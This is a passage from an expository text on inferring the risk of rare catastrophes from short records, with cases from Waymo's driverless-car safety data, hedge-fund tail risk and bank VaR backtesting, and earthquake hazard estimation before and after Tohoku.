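Human drivers set a much lower standard. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is one death in about 3 million hours. They calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles instead.

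Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the shorter distance. But that record includes a death in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another. The Waymo car did nothing wrong, but fair comparisons with human drivers include crashes regardless of fault.

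Waymo compares its crash counts with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

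Chance can't plausibly explain these differences. The fleet had only three serious crashes, but its long-run average over this distance is unlikely to be above nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

A more serious concern is that the figure for human drivers may be wrong. Waymo's researchers take it from police reports and adjust it for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. They correct for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. However, the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on city streets that have been mapped in advance.

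Peer reviewers have examined an earlier version of the comparison. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises that study, which covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer figures extend the same benchmarks. Together, the two sets of figures strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the streets they use, and that support now extends to serious injuries.

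Waymo's data do not yet support the same claim about deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, which are far more common. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in only one, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time.

There is a good argument that deaths have fallen too. Many fatal crashes are more violent versions of crashes that cause serious injuries, and Waymo's cars have far fewer of those than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had. But this argument depends on the worst crashes having the same causes as the rest, much as the claims manager's fitted curve depended on refinery fires following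 the pattern of warehouse fires.

Suppose the software had a fault that made a car drive into a crowd once in 500 million miles and kill ten people. That fault alone would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. It would also have a 58% chance of never appearing in 271 million miles. Waymo's figures show no sign of such a fault, but they can't rule one out.

### Which version has the record?

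Those miles come from many versions of the software and include none driven by the next version. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars without a human driver in four more cities and had begun testing its sixth-generation system in a new car model. Most updates are much smaller, but even a small one raises the question of how much of the old record still applies.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that when ordinary software fails and a programmer fixes the fault, the fix may introduce a new one, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. Engineers can't be confident that the program is even as reliable as it was before the failure unless they are confident that the fix was harmless, and showing that by running the program may take a long time. They can limit the danger by isolating the part they change, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour anywhere.

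Users may not understand how or why an update has changed a model's reasoning or behaviour. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this "update opacity". In his example, a doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms and medical history, one before an update and one after, and the model gives them different diagnoses.

She can't assume that the later diagnosis is better. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes made a model less accurate, and in which changing only the order of the data produced a substantially different model. He also describes evidence that people and models working together do much worse just after an update, because the people have learned when to trust the old version. Their performance recovers as they learn the new one, but patients could come to harm in the meantime.

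A driverless taxi has no driver who must learn when to trust it, but the company still has to decide how far to trust each new version. It could give the old version's record no weight and estimate how soon the new version could build up its own. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to Quartz, so the fleet was adding about 17 million a month.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to match it | Time at 17 million miles a month |
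|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | less than 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | less than a month |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months |

If the whole fleet uses one version for three months, that version's record can therefore be enough to show that it causes no more serious injuries than human drivers do. A company that updates its software more than once a year will never have a long enough record of any one version to show the same for deaths. It has to argue that successive versions are similar enough for their records to be combined, and the crash figures don't establish that.

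Waymo calls those figures retrospective and instead decides whether to release a version using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, followed by a formal review. Developers can also run a new version on situations the old one encountered, which may reveal faults before the new version carries passengers, but only in the situations they test.

### When the whole fleet fails at once

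On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out the traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the streets. The software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that the car could go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked traffic until the company suspended its service.

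This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many units fail together. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need remote help 1% of the time, independently of one another. About ten will need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 25 do is less than one in 10,000, so a company might hire only enough staff to help 25 at once. If a power cut then makes a third of the cars need help at the same time, more than 300 will be left waiting, a risk that years of ordinary operation would not have revealed.

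Miles driven are also the wrong measure of experience with such events, because a fleet may drive 271 million miles and meet only a few large power cuts. If it handled three of them without failure, that record would be almost no evidence about the fourth. By the method behind the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The claims manager had the same problem because her thousand fires came from only 20 clients.

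A software update can give a whole fleet of driverless cars the same new fault overnight, which doesn't happen to human drivers. A telephone network has failed this way. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service per year, until a large outage in January 1990. AT&T had recently installed new software on its long-distance switches. When one switch reset itself, the messages it sent afterwards triggered a bug in neighbouring switches, which then reset and passed the problem on. About half of the calls on the network failed for about nine hours. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same software and so had the same bug.

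Separate hardware doesn't always help either. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

A driverless-taxi company can limit the harm from a bad update without knowing how likely one is. If it sends each update to 1% of its cars first and waits, a fault that appears quickly will affect only those cars. A fault with a rare trigger may stay hidden until every car has the update. A power cut affects cars running old and new versions alike, so the company also needs cars that can cross a junction without working traffic lights or remote help, or enough staff to help all the cars at once.

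## Investment funds and bank risk models

In finance, the risk that will eventually ruin a fund can also be the source of its profits, because other investors pay the fund to bear it. Until the fund fails, its record looks better than those of its safer rivals. A hidden fault in a driverless car, by contrast, doesn't improve the car's record before it causes a crash.

### A fair bet that looks like skill

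Suppose a fund makes a bet every year that has a 10% chance of losing everything and otherwise gains 11.1%. The bet's expected gain is zero, since 0.9 × 1.111 = 1. Yet the fund has a 59% chance of showing steady profits for five years and a 35% chance of showing them for ten. After ten good years each dollar has become $2.87, and the returns look exactly like those of a manager who earns 11.1% a year by skill. A record can easily miss a rare, enormous loss, as the mixture argument showed, and here a manager can take on the risk of such a loss deliberately.

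In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a manager, Oz, who raises $100 million for a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool that often keeps its holdings secret. He sells 111 options, each of which pays $1 million if the same event, which has a 10% chance, happens within the year. Buyers pay $100,000 per option, giving Oz about $111 million in total, which he puts into US Treasury bills yielding 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund grows by 15.5% that year. If it does, the option holders receive $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz charges the industry's usual fees, 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark, and can expect to collect more than $19 million over five years.

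An investor who looks for steady records raises her chance of choosing an imitator. Suppose half of all managers are imitators like Oz and half are skilled and honest, with a profit in 70% of years. Only 17% of the skilled managers will have five profitable years in a row, compared with 59% of the imitators. Imitators will then run 78% of the funds with a perfect five-year record. Similarly, if the claims manager's firm promotes the underwriters with the steadiest profits, it may promote those who sold refinery cover too cheaply.

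Luck also improves the records that investors see. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) illustrates this with the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. In a simple model where no manager has any skill and every true ratio is zero, the best of 30 funds still shows a ratio of about 2. Few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of closed funds, so investors who consult one see mostly survivors.

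### Why pay cannot separate them

In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled imitators using returns alone.

Foster and Young's proof relies on an unskilled manager's ability to copy a skilled manager's returns without knowing how she earns them. If her fund outgrows its benchmark by a factor of G, he can match its returns with a probability of at least 1/G. For example, to beat Treasury bills by 10% in one year, he can sell options that have about a 9.1% chance of wiping out the fund. The money from the sale makes the fund 10% larger, and the fund keeps that gain unless the options pay out. His chance of succeeding ten years in a row is 38.6%. Foster and Young estimate that a manager who does this starting with $100 million would earn more than $40 million in fees on average.

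They examine four common remedies:

- Investors can pay a bonus only when the fund reaches a new high. An imitator's fund does so every year until it crashes.
- They can postpone the bonus for ten years. The imitator then has a 38.6% chance of receiving about $43 million, which is worth nearly $17 million on average, and he collects the 2% fee in the meantime.
- They can make the manager invest his own money in the fund. But the options are a fair bet for him too, so on average his stake costs him nothing.
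- They can demand a deposit, D, which he forfeits if the fund crashes.

The deposit deters skilled managers as much as imitators, although it looks the most promising. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit herself and turned it into D × G, so she accepts the job only if her fee is more than D(G − 1). An imitator earns the fee with probability 1/G and otherwise loses the deposit, so he accepts if fee/G is more than D(1 − 1/G). Multiplying both sides by G gives the same condition, that the fee is more than D(G − 1).

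This assumes the imitator cares only about his average earnings, but a manager who dreads losing his savings might stay away. Foster and Young reply that he could spread the risk by setting up several funds that appear to be independent. That would suit a swindler, but many managers who take such risks probably believe in their own skill and would see no reason to do it. A large deposit might work better on them than the theorem suggests.

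Returns carry some evidence of skill. Foster and Young contrast pay schemes with performance measures, some of which can't be gamed. They later developed a test along these lines with the statistician Robert Stine. An unskilled manager who only matches the benchmark on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of growing a fund to 20 times the benchmark, because a higher chance would raise his average above it. A manager who reaches that multiple therefore passes the test at the usual 5% level, however he traded. But at 10% a year above the benchmark, reaching it takes 31 years. If an investor picked him as the best of 30 candidates, she should require 600 times the benchmark, which would take 67 years.

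### A simulated fund with six losing months

Lo used real market prices to simulate an imitator, a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners, from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund sold put options on the S&P 500 share index. A put lets its buyer sell at a fixed price, so the seller must pay if the market falls below that price. The fund's puts had fixed prices about 7% below the index's level at the time of sale and expired within three months.

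| | Simulated fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, which should have been a warning. But it gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%, so an investor could easily have taken the episode as proof that the fund could survive a crisis.

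Lo's simulated fund had not faced a market fall large enough to ruin it. On 19 October 1987, a little over four years before the simulation begins, the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a day. The fund started with $10 million and sold 2,300 put contracts, each covering 100 units of the index, at a strike price of 360 when the index stood at 387. A 20% fall would have taken the index to about 310. After subtracting what buyers had paid for the puts, the fund would have lost at least $10.5 million, more than its entire capital.

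Real funds can have similar exposures. Foster and Young cite 2004 research which found that many funds investing in shares have returns like a put seller's, though this doesn't show that their managers intended it. Lo found the pattern in an index of hedge funds that bought emerging-market shares. The index tended to rise by only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, which makes the funds look almost independent of the American market, but it tended to fall by 1.49% for each 1% fall.

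### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994 with a team of admired traders and economists, including Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. It looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices and bet that the gap would close. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. After fees, it returned 20% in its first ten months, then 43%, 41% and 17% in the next three years.

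In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had bet that price gaps between similar assets would close, but they widened. The fund lost about $4.6 billion in under four months, more than 90% of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared wider damage and arranged for 14 banks to put in $3.6 billion and take over the fund.

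Before the crisis, a dollar invested in the fund had grown to about 2.3 times what it would have been worth in Treasury bills. An unskilled manager could have had up to a 43% chance of doing as well, so the record was weak evidence of skill, although the partners almost certainly had some. They certainly believed in the strategy, since they had invested their own money in it and lost about $1.9 billion.

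LTCM held many positions in many countries, which should have protected it if the positions had been independent. Lo explains why past returns can make positions look more independent than they are. In his example, a catastrophe hits all funds in one period out of 1,000, and the variance it adds to their returns is ten times their ordinary variance. The correlation between two funds is less than 0.01 over all periods, but about 0.91 during the catastrophe.

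Concentrated bets can fail quickly. The hedge fund Amaranth lost more than $6 billion, about 66%, in September 2006, as Stulz recounts in *Hedge Funds*.

### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks also trade with borrowed money, and supervisors want them to hold enough capital to absorb their losses. Many banks estimate those losses with a model that calculates Value at Risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100.

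Supervisors can check a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts against its record of gains and losses. *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out the method introduced by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards. Supervisors count breaches, which are days when the bank lost more than its VaR, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate 99% VaR model should have two or three. This test is feasible because the forecasts are daily. For an event that happens in 5% of years, Lo calculates that estimating the probability to within two percentage points either way would take 475 years of data.

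The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, places a bank in the green zone for up to four breaches, the amber zone for five to nine and the red zone for ten or more. The probabilities below follow from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assumes that breaches are independent.

| True breach rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
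| 1% (as claimed) | 89% | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A model that breaches twice as often as the bank claims still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone in a given year. The Committee could lower the limit, but that would penalize a larger number of accurate models, so it uses the amber zone for results that either an accurate or an inaccurate model might produce. A longer record makes the bad model easier to detect, because it has only about an 8% chance of three green years in a row if the years are independent and the bank doesn't change the model.

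A bank in the amber zone must hold more capital. Five breaches raise the multiplier applied to its model's figure from 1.50 to 1.70, an increase of 13%. That is about enough to correct a model that breaches on 2% of days instead of 1% if losses follow a bell curve, but a power-law tail with an exponent of 3 would require a 26% increase. The Committee acknowledges that fat tails may call for larger increases.

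The count also ignores the size of losses, which is a worse defect. A trading desk that loses $1 billion on one day in 200 and makes a small profit on all the others has a 99% VaR of zero, because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days. A model that reports this VaR is accurate and has about a 99% chance of landing in the green zone each year.

Actual banks have shown a milder form of this. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien studied six large American banks from 1998 to 2000 and found that most had losses beyond VaR less often than their models implied. When these breaches occurred, the losses were sometimes far larger than VaR, and they tended to cluster, especially in the months around LTCM's collapse. A supervisor who only counted breaches would have thought the models too cautious.

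### Averaging the worst days

Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 2.5%. The desk that loses $1 billion on one day in 200 does so on a fifth of its worst 2.5% of days, so its expected shortfall is about $200 million. Expected shortfall also rises relative to VaR as the tail gets thicker. If losses beyond VaR follow a power law, expected shortfall is 1.5 times the VaR at the same level when the tail exponent is 3, and six times when it is 1.2.

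The Basel standard now bases capital for approved trading models on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, and banks must calibrate it to a period of market stress. If losses follow a bell curve, expected shortfall at this level is almost the same as 99% VaR, so the change from VaR matters mainly when tails are fatter.

Expected shortfall forecasts are harder to check. To compare two forecasters fairly, a supervisor wants a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports the true value. Squared error works for an average. For a 99% VaR, she can weight each dollar of error 99 times as heavily when the loss is above the forecast as when it is below. But Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* that no such penalty exists in general for expected shortfall alone.

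A small example shows why. It uses the average of the worst half of outcomes, which is easier to calculate than the worst 2.5%.

1. Portfolio A always loses $2 million, so the average of its worst half is $2 million.
2. Portfolio B loses $4 million a quarter of the time and otherwise loses nothing. Half of its worst outcomes are losses of $4 million and half are zero, so the average is again $2 million.
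3. Now a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds. If a valid penalty existed, a forecast of $2 million would minimise it for A and for B, and so for the coin toss as well.
4. But the worst half of the combined outcomes contains three losses of $2 million for every loss of $4 million. Their average is $2.5 million, so the penalty would reward the wrong forecast.

The difficulty disappears if forecasters must also report where the worst half begins, which is their VaR. It begins at $2 million for A and at zero for B, so the two portfolios no longer call for the same forecast. More generally, once VaR is known, expected shortfall at the level p is

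VaR + (average amount by which losses exceed VaR) / (1 − p)

Days without a breach count as zero in that average. Because averages can have a valid penalty, the pair can be scored together. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 how to construct such a score for essentially any distribution with a finite mean.

Joint scoring makes the comparison fair on average, but it can't make up for large losses missing from the record. At the 97.5% level, losses exceed VaR on only about six days a year. The desk in the example has a 29% chance of going a year without a $1 billion loss, and in such a year a model that left out such losses would score better than the correct one.

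The Basel rules don't require joint scoring. Although banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, supervisors test their models by counting VaR breaches, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is loose, since by the Basel Committee's probabilities, a model that breaches on 5% of days has a 52% chance of staying within it.

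Another test takes the daily profits and losses that the desk's risk model calculates from market movements and compares them with those from the bank's full pricing system. If their rank correlation is below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk must switch to a standard formula. The test can show that the model omits something that affects prices every day, but it could miss an omission that matters only in a crisis. For risks with too few market prices to model, the standard requires separate capital based on a stress scenario. Under the Basel Committee's timetable, the profit-and-loss test was to affect capital requirements from January 2024, but each country must adopt the rules itself, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have postponed them.

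### Medallion's many small bets

The best-known counterexample to this suspicion is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. The fund is extremely secretive and mostly manages the money of the firm's own staff. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that it earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. The economist Bradford Cornell calculated that a dollar compounding at the fund's returns would have become nearly $4 million, compared with about $20 in American shares.

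Medallion therefore outgrew the stock market by a factor of roughly 200,000. By the test that follows from Foster and Young's work, an unskilled manager would have had at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of doing that. Even among 10,000 unskilled managers, about as many as there were hedge funds in 2008, the chance that any of them would have done it is at most 5%. The comparison is a little too favourable to Medallion, because a manager who borrows to buy more shares can expect to beat the market without skill. But a plausible amount of borrowing is unlikely to explain so large a lead.

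Medallion's record is also more informative than LTCM's because the fund makes very large numbers of small bets, many of which last only days or less. If a fund wins 51% of its bets, with wins and losses of equal size, 22,500 independent bets are enough to put its total three standard deviations above an even split. A busy fund could make that many in weeks. Someone who sells puts every month for eight years makes 96 sales, but nearly all of them depend on the market not crashing. An investor can learn little from the number of trades unless she knows how many of them could fail together.

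Medallion's bets can fail together too. In August 2007 many funds that traded by computer lost heavily within a few days, apparently because they held similar shares and some had to sell at once. Medallion was among them, though it recovered and had an excellent year. It has also borrowed heavily. Senate investigators reported in 2014 that it had held some positions through options from two banks that gave it leverage of up to 20 to 1. Those options also limited the fund's losses on the positions, a protection that would not be visible in its returns.

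Medallion's record is very strong evidence that its managers had skill, but weaker evidence about the worst loss the fund could suffer. It also provides little evidence about Renaissance's other funds. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the firm's main share fund for outside investors lost about a fifth of its value.

### What investors ask for beyond returns

Some investors first check that the returns are real. Bernard Madoff reported steady profits for years on trades he never made, so these investors want an independent firm to hold the assets and another to audit them.

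Investors may also ask what the fund owns. Jorion (2018), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, notes that past returns offer no information about new instruments and are slow to reflect a change in a manager's style. The holdings of Lo's first fund would have revealed its risk at once, because they consisted of puts. But Lo describes a second hypothetical fund, which owned only ordinary shares and cash. It bought more of a share when the price fell and sold some when the price rose, and in one week it went from 5,850 shares to 33,013. These trades reproduced the risk of having sold a put. An investor who saw the holdings each week might have thought the manager was just looking for bargains.

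She therefore needs to know how the fund will trade and how much it has borrowed, as well as what it holds. If a fund has $25 of assets for each dollar of capital, a 4% fall in the value of those assets wipes out its capital. Regulators want this information too. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required hedge funds to report their risks, which they do on Form PF. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (Flood and Monin, 2016) uses simulated portfolios to study how precisely the form measures the risks of funds that hold options.

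A stress test estimates what a fund would lose in a particular disaster, whether or not one has happened during the fund's lifetime. If an investor had asked about a 20% fall in the S&P 500, Lo's fund would have had to report that it would lose everything. The claims manager runs a similar test when she gives her model an invented refinery fire. Testing Lo's fund has the advantage that the contract fixes what a put seller owes. A fund like LTCM is harder to test because its losses depended on how other investors behaved and whether anyone would buy what it had to sell.

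Many investors also want managers to have their own money in the fund. This should deter managers who know they are gambling and fear losing that money, but it didn't deter LTCM's partners, who didn't think they were gambling. Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, suggest that managers could instead guarantee that losses won't exceed a certain level, as a carmaker offers a warranty. The guarantee would protect investors only to the extent that the manager could pay.

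An investor who puts 2% of her savings into a hedge fund, without borrowing, can lose no more than that 2%, whatever the manager does. She can then reasonably rely on a record that would not justify investing everything. But a fund's lenders and trading partners may have far more at stake than its investors, which is why 14 banks were willing to rescue LTCM.

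## Earthquake forecasts

An investor can limit her stake in a fund to 2% of her savings, but a city on a fault can't limit its exposure in the same way. Its engineers have to decide how much shaking and how high a tsunami to build for, and the earthquake that matters most may have no precedent in their records. Seismologists forecast how many earthquakes above a given magnitude to expect in an area over some period, because they can't predict the time, place and size of individual ones. Small earthquakes are common enough to test these forecasts well, but for the largest ones, seismologists have to extrapolate from the small ones or rely on the physics of faults.

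### A fat tail on a logarithmic scale

Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7 or more, which are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 8 or more. Wyss (2012) explains that the makers of hazard maps use this pattern to estimate the probability of large earthquakes from the number of small ones. It is called the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

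Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1.

The tail looks thin only because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. The energy an earthquake releases is proportional to 10^(1.5M), so one step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Rewriting the law in terms of energy gives a power law:

P(energy > x) ∝ x^(−b/1.5)

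When b is 1, the tail exponent is about 0.67. Because this is below 1, the average energy would be infinite if magnitudes had no upper limit.

Suppose a stretch of plate boundary has one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in an average year, and b is exactly 1.

| Magnitude | Average time between earthquakes | Average energy per year (one magnitude-6 earthquake = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 1.1 years | 4 |
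| 7 to 8 | 11 years | 14 |
| 8 to 9 | 110 years | 43 |
| 9 to 10 | 1,100 years | 137 |

Earthquakes in each magnitude band release about three times as much total energy as those in the band below, because they are a tenth as common but each releases 32 times as much energy. A single magnitude-9 earthquake releases as much energy as all the smaller earthquakes in the region over 500 years. Yet a century of records has a 90% chance of including no magnitude-9 earthquake.

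The damage an earthquake does depends on where it strikes as well as how much energy it releases. A magnitude-6 earthquake under a city can kill more people than a magnitude-8 earthquake far from land. But the largest earthquakes shake much wider areas, and those under the sea can cause tsunamis along hundreds of kilometres of coast.

### Why a catalogue cannot supply the limit

Earthquake magnitude must have a maximum, because no fault can release infinite energy. Raising that maximum by one unit roughly triples the long-run average energy release. *Estimation of the maximum magnitude in the framework of a doubly-truncated Gutenberg-Richter model* (Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl, 2011) examines how well the maximum can be estimated from a catalogue of past earthquakes if magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law up to that point and no larger earthquakes occur. Even under this convenient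 assumption, a catalogue usually gives no finite upper confidence limit for the maximum.

The rule of three explains why. A statistician can reject a proposed maximum only if the largest earthquake in the catalogue is surprisingly small for it. Suppose the largest in a century of records from the region above had a magnitude of 7.8. If there were no maximum, the law would predict about 1.6 larger earthquakes per century, and the chance of seeing none would be about 20%. That chance is too high to reject even an infinite maximum with 95% confidence. Rejecting it would require a century without any earthquake above about 7.5, because the law predicts about three above that magnitude per century.

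If the region's true maximum magnitude is 9, only about one century in 18 will be quiet enough to give a finite upper limit, and about nine in ten of those limits will be too low. For example, a century whose largest earthquake was magnitude 7.4 gives an upper limit of about 8.0.

Comparing two proposed values is easier than estimating the maximum magnitude from scratch. *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (2014) considers when a catalogue can show that one value fits the data better than the other. The record needed can still be long. Rejecting a maximum of 9 for the region in favour of 8.2 would take about 570 years without an earthquake above 8.2.

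Other researchers have used extreme value theory to estimate the maximum magnitude, as *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) does for the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Holschneider and his colleagues would rather ask about a fixed period. In the region above, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more in the next 50 years is about 5%. An engineer can use that figure, but it assumes that the law still holds at magnitude 9, and she may not be able to confirm that from her catalogue.

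### What faults and plates can show

Geologists can measure two things that limit how large an earthquake can be. One is the size of the fault. An earthquake's magnitude depends on its seismic moment, which is the area of fault that slips multiplied by the average distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. If an area 500 km long and 200 km wide slips by 10 metres, the magnitude is about 9.0. A fault 20 km long and 15 km deep would have to slip by more than three kilometres to match that, which is not physically plausible. Geologists can therefore rule out a magnitude-9 earthquake on the small fault without thousands of years of observations.

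The other is how fast the plates on either side move. Over the long run, the slip in earthquakes and any slip that happens without them must add up to the motion of the plates, which satellites can measure to within millimetres a year. A catalogue can't reveal the long-run average when the tail exponent is 0.67, because most of the total comes from earthquakes it doesn't contain. Plate motion gives that average even if the record has no large earthquakes, provided geologists know how much of the motion happens without earthquakes.

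### Tohoku, 2011

Before 2011, the Japanese government divided the plate boundary off northeastern Japan into segments and assigned each a likely magnitude, mostly between 7 and 8 and at most about 8.2. It estimated a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years. This was a reasonable reading of the record, since the region had produced many earthquakes of that size. Live Science reports that the area had seen few earthquakes above magnitude 8 in 1,100 years, although one in 1933 had a magnitude of 8.4 and one in 869 may have reached 8.3.

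On 11 March 2011 several segments broke together in an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or 9.1. It released at least 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. The tsunami was about 14 metres high at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose owners had prepared for about 6 metres, and three reactors melted down. More than 18,000 people died or went missing along the coast, nearly all because of the tsunami.

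Under the physical argument, an earthquake this large would have been possible. The part of the boundary that broke was roughly 500 km by 200 km, and the Pacific plate moves towards Japan at about 8 cm a year. At that speed, 10 metres of motion builds up in 125 years. If earthquakes released all of this motion and none was larger than magnitude 8.2, the area would need a magnitude-8.2 earthquake every eight years. Even if three-quarters of the motion happened without earthquakes, it would need one every 32 years, and the historical record contains far fewer than that.

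So either nearly all the motion was quiet or the boundary sometimes produced much larger earthquakes. The Gutenberg–Richter law makes it possible to work out how large. If the area has one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more per year, as in the table, the maximum depends on the share of plate motion that earthquakes release:

| Share of plate motion released in earthquakes | Maximum magnitude |
|---|---|
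| 10% | 8.2 |
| 25% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 9.6 |

A maximum magnitude of 8.2 therefore required about 90% of the motion to occur without earthquakes. Satellite measurements from before 2011 suggested that the share was lower, because strain appeared to be building up along the boundary. But most of the stations were on land, far from the trench, so the true share was uncertain.

Kagan and Jackson (2013), in *Tohoku earthquake*, made a more careful version of this calculation for subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. They estimated the corner magnitude, above which earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law implies, at between 9.0 and 9.7 in every zone, with no statistically significant differences between zones. Their method also predicted about five magnitude-9 earthquakes per century worldwide, and there had been five. They published this after the Tohoku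 earthquake, when it was easier to see which argument to trust, but the geophysicist Robert McCaffrey had already argued in 2008 that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude-9 earthquake in any subduction zone.

Physical reasoning had also helped to mislead people. In 1980 seismologists noticed that the known magnitude-9 earthquakes had all happened where young sea floor was sinking quickly, and offered a physical explanation. The sea floor off Tohoku is old, so by this rule a magnitude-9 earthquake seemed unlikely there. Stein and Okal (2011), in *The Size of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake Need Not Have Been a Surprise*, point out that the pattern matched the data available in 1980. It failed in December 2004, when a magnitude-9 earthquake struck off Sumatra. The 1980 rule rested on the same short record as the assessments it was supposed to improve. The argument from plate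 motion doesn't depend on that record, because the plates must move whether or not anyone has recorded the resulting earthquakes.

### Do surprises refute a hazard map?

A seismic hazard map usually shows the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. To draw one, seismologists estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size, calculate the shaking that each earthquake would cause at a site, and add up the probabilities. Governments base building codes on the results.

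*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) observes that the Tohoku earthquake and those in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 all struck places that maps had shown as relatively safe. It argues that records are almost always too short to show where and how often large earthquakes happen, so mapmakers fill the gaps with their own preconceptions. According to EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*, every earthquake that killed ten or more people in Japan between 1979 and 2011 happened in an area that the national map rated low-hazard.

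In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) were not persuaded to give up the method. They accused its critics of confusing observations of earthquakes with calculations of shaking. A few surprises also don't show that a probabilistic map is wrong. Suppose a map gives the level of shaking that each of 200 independent areas has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. Even if the map is perfectly accurate, shaking should exceed the mapped level in about 20 of those areas over that period, so critics who start with the disasters will always find examples.

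This is a good defence of the method, but a weaker one of the map for Tohoku. The map's makers had left out a magnitude-9 earthquake entirely, rather than giving it a small probability and being unlucky. Hanks and colleagues can correctly reply that the mistake was in the list of earthquakes and not in how the probabilities were combined, but a city that uses the map also relies on that list.

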